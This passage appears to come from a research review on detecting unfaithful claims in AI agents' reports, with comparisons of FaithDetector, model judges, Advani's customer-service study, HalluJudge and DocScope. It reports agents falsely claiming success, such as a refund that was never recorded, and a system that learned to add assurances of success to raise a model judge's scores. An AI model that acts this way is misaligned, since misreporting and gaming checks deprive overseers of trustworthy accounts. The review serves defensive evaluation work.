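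In one test report, the agent claimed that a list had "infinite scroll", meaning that more items load as the user scrolls, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector detected the difference, and the plain request did not. In another report, the agent claimed that installing some software had created a particular file. The annotators accepted this claim because the file hadn't existed before, the installation had succeeded, and the installation normally creates that file. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had never confirmed that the file was there.

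A diff would have settled the second case by listing the new file. FaithDetector uses the agent's records rather than comparing saved states, so it can miss some of the same changes as the agent. If the agent had told the organiser that no dates had changed, FaithDetector might have found nothing to contradict the claim, but c4 in the diff would have shown that it was false.

The scores may be somewhat generous, because the researchers excluded claims they couldn't settle from the available records, and they acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector. The plain request may have done badly partly because it let the model stop after finding a few problems, whereas FaithDetector had to judge every claim it identified.

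### A judge that believed too much

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used a model to judge claims in agents' reports, but the judge failed validation. A person who hadn't seen the model's verdicts checked 99 of the claims it had judged, deciding whether any action in the session's log supported each one. The model marked 67% of the claims as supported, and the person marked 36%.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
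|---|---|---|
| Person: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Person: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

They agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 55.6%. Two judges who gave these proportions of verdicts at random would agree on 45.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

κ = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

The errors mostly favoured the agent. Of the 63 claims that the person rejected, the model accepted 37, or 59%.

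FaithDetector let through only 13% of unfaithful claims, but the two tests differ in almost every respect.

| | Yang and colleagues | Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Claims | Those in sampled reports that annotators could settle | Those that simple matching rules could not place |
| Evidence | The earlier conversation and tool records | Candidate actions from the session's log |
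| Question | Do the records support the claim's scope, conditions and version? | Does an action in the log support the claim? |

Claude Haiku 4.5 is smaller and older than GPT-6 Astra, and it had harder claims to check. A rule matched any file or command named in a report to the log if it appeared there, which left the vaguer statements for the model. The researchers also chose the 99 claims to represent each of the model's possible verdicts, so 67% and 36% are not estimates for reports in general.

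People also found the question difficult. In an earlier round that offered "partly supported" as a third option, the coder chose it for 77% of the claims. A claim like "All tests pass" is hard to judge because a strict reader wants to see a command that ran the tests, while a lenient one may accept a command that searched the test files.

With so many differences, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the model. In Yang and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra missed 40% of unfaithful claims when given a plain request, which suggests that a strong model isn't enough. For an office product, the safest course is to test its checker against people's judgements on the kind of file the product handles.

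### Confident wording and missing records

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. Their tasks, such as bookings and refunds, are closer to office work than coding is. Software compared the final state of the database with the required one to determine whether each task had succeeded. One agent told a customer that it had processed a refund of $686, but the database contained no such refund.

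Advani then asked five language models to judge from the transcripts whether the agents had completed their tasks. He scored the judges by the chance that they would rate a falsely claimed success as more doubtful than a real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help.

Confident wording seems to have misled the judges, which rated failed runs as more complete when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure. The best score, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 after Advani had removed the agent's closing message. All five judges are older models, and newer ones may be less affected by such wording. The finding still suggests that a checker of change summaries should be given one sentence and its computed changes, without the rest of the agent's message.

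A much simpler program, which Advani trained on the wording of earlier transcripts, scored 0.83 on new tasks. If staff could review only 10% of the transcripts, the program's picks would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of its picks would be false alarms, and its score fell to about 0.7 when it was moved between the airline and the shop. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, warn that much of the reported success at detecting agents' failures comes from regularities that have little to do with understanding those failures. For example, failed runs tend to be longer, so a program can do well by measuring length.

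Wording is also easy to change. In a small test, Advani rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, which flipped about 20% to 25% of verdicts from both the judges and the simpler programs. Developers could cause the same problem by training an agent to satisfy its checker. Yang and colleagues cite a system that learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores from a model judge but not its accuracy.

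For high-stakes uses, Advani recommends checking the state directly. If an agent reports that it issued a refund, a diff of the database shows whether a new refund was recorded, however confidently the report is worded.

### Review comments, documents and tables

*HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the diff to check comments that a language model writes when it reviews programmers' changes at Atlassian, a software company. Three researchers labelled 143 comments by hand and found that 32 made at least one claim that the diff did not support. In a typical example, a comment warns of a security flaw in a database query, but the change contains no query.

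The best version of HalluJudge used Gemini 3 and had an F1 score of 0.85. It prompted the model to argue first that the comment fitted the diff and then that it didn't, match each claim to lines of the diff, and weigh the results. A direct request with a scoring guide scored 0.82 and cost less than a cent per comment. The gap is much smaller than the one between FaithDetector and its plain request, perhaps because even HalluJudge's direct request defined what counted as unsupported.

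The 0.85 can't be used to calculate how many unsupported comments go undetected, because the paper's scores are probably averages over supported and unsupported comments, and 78% of the sample was supported. The weakest version has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.64, which would give an F1 of 0.69 if all three described the same group of comments, but the paper reports 0.67.

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also compared HalluJudge's verdicts with programmers' reactions to 557 other comments. Of the comments that HalluJudge accepted, 67% to 72% had received a thumbs-up, depending on the version. Accepting comments at random would have done almost as well, because 66% of all 557 comments had received one. A thumbs-up is also a weak test of accuracy, since it can mean that a comment was helpful or polite.

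*DocScope* (2026) tested whether models agreed with people about the factual consistency of answers based on long documents. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each matched the human verdict about 91% of the time. Their kappas were between 0.77 and 0.79, far higher than the 0.185 for claims about agents' actions. This suggests that current models can judge a statement well when they are given the evidence, as they would be if a summary sentence came with its computed changes.

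DocScope's documents didn't change, though, so it didn't test whether models can tell if a sentence correctly describes the difference between two versions. A test that plants errors in summaries of edited spreadsheets would be more informative, but such tests are hard to find. The test would need cases like c3, where the displayed number is right but the description is wrong, and summaries that swap the old and new values.

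### After a sentence fails

A missed error can take a while to correct. In the sessions that Yang and colleagues traced, dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. Half the cases took less than six minutes, but a few took much longer.

A false alarm about a claimed change can do much less harm. If the checker wrongly rejects "The suppliers are now in order of cost", the software can show the organiser the template sentence for c2 instead, which is slightly stiffer but still true. So a product can use a strict checker that rejects some good sentences, as long as every rejected sentence has diff entries to fall back on.

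The computed diff has no entries for process claims or reasons. For a process claim, the software can print what the log contains. Instead of "Checked the deposit dates", the organiser might read "The agent read the deposit dates. The log shows no comparison with another source." For a reason, the software can quote the request or email that gives it, or leave the reason out.
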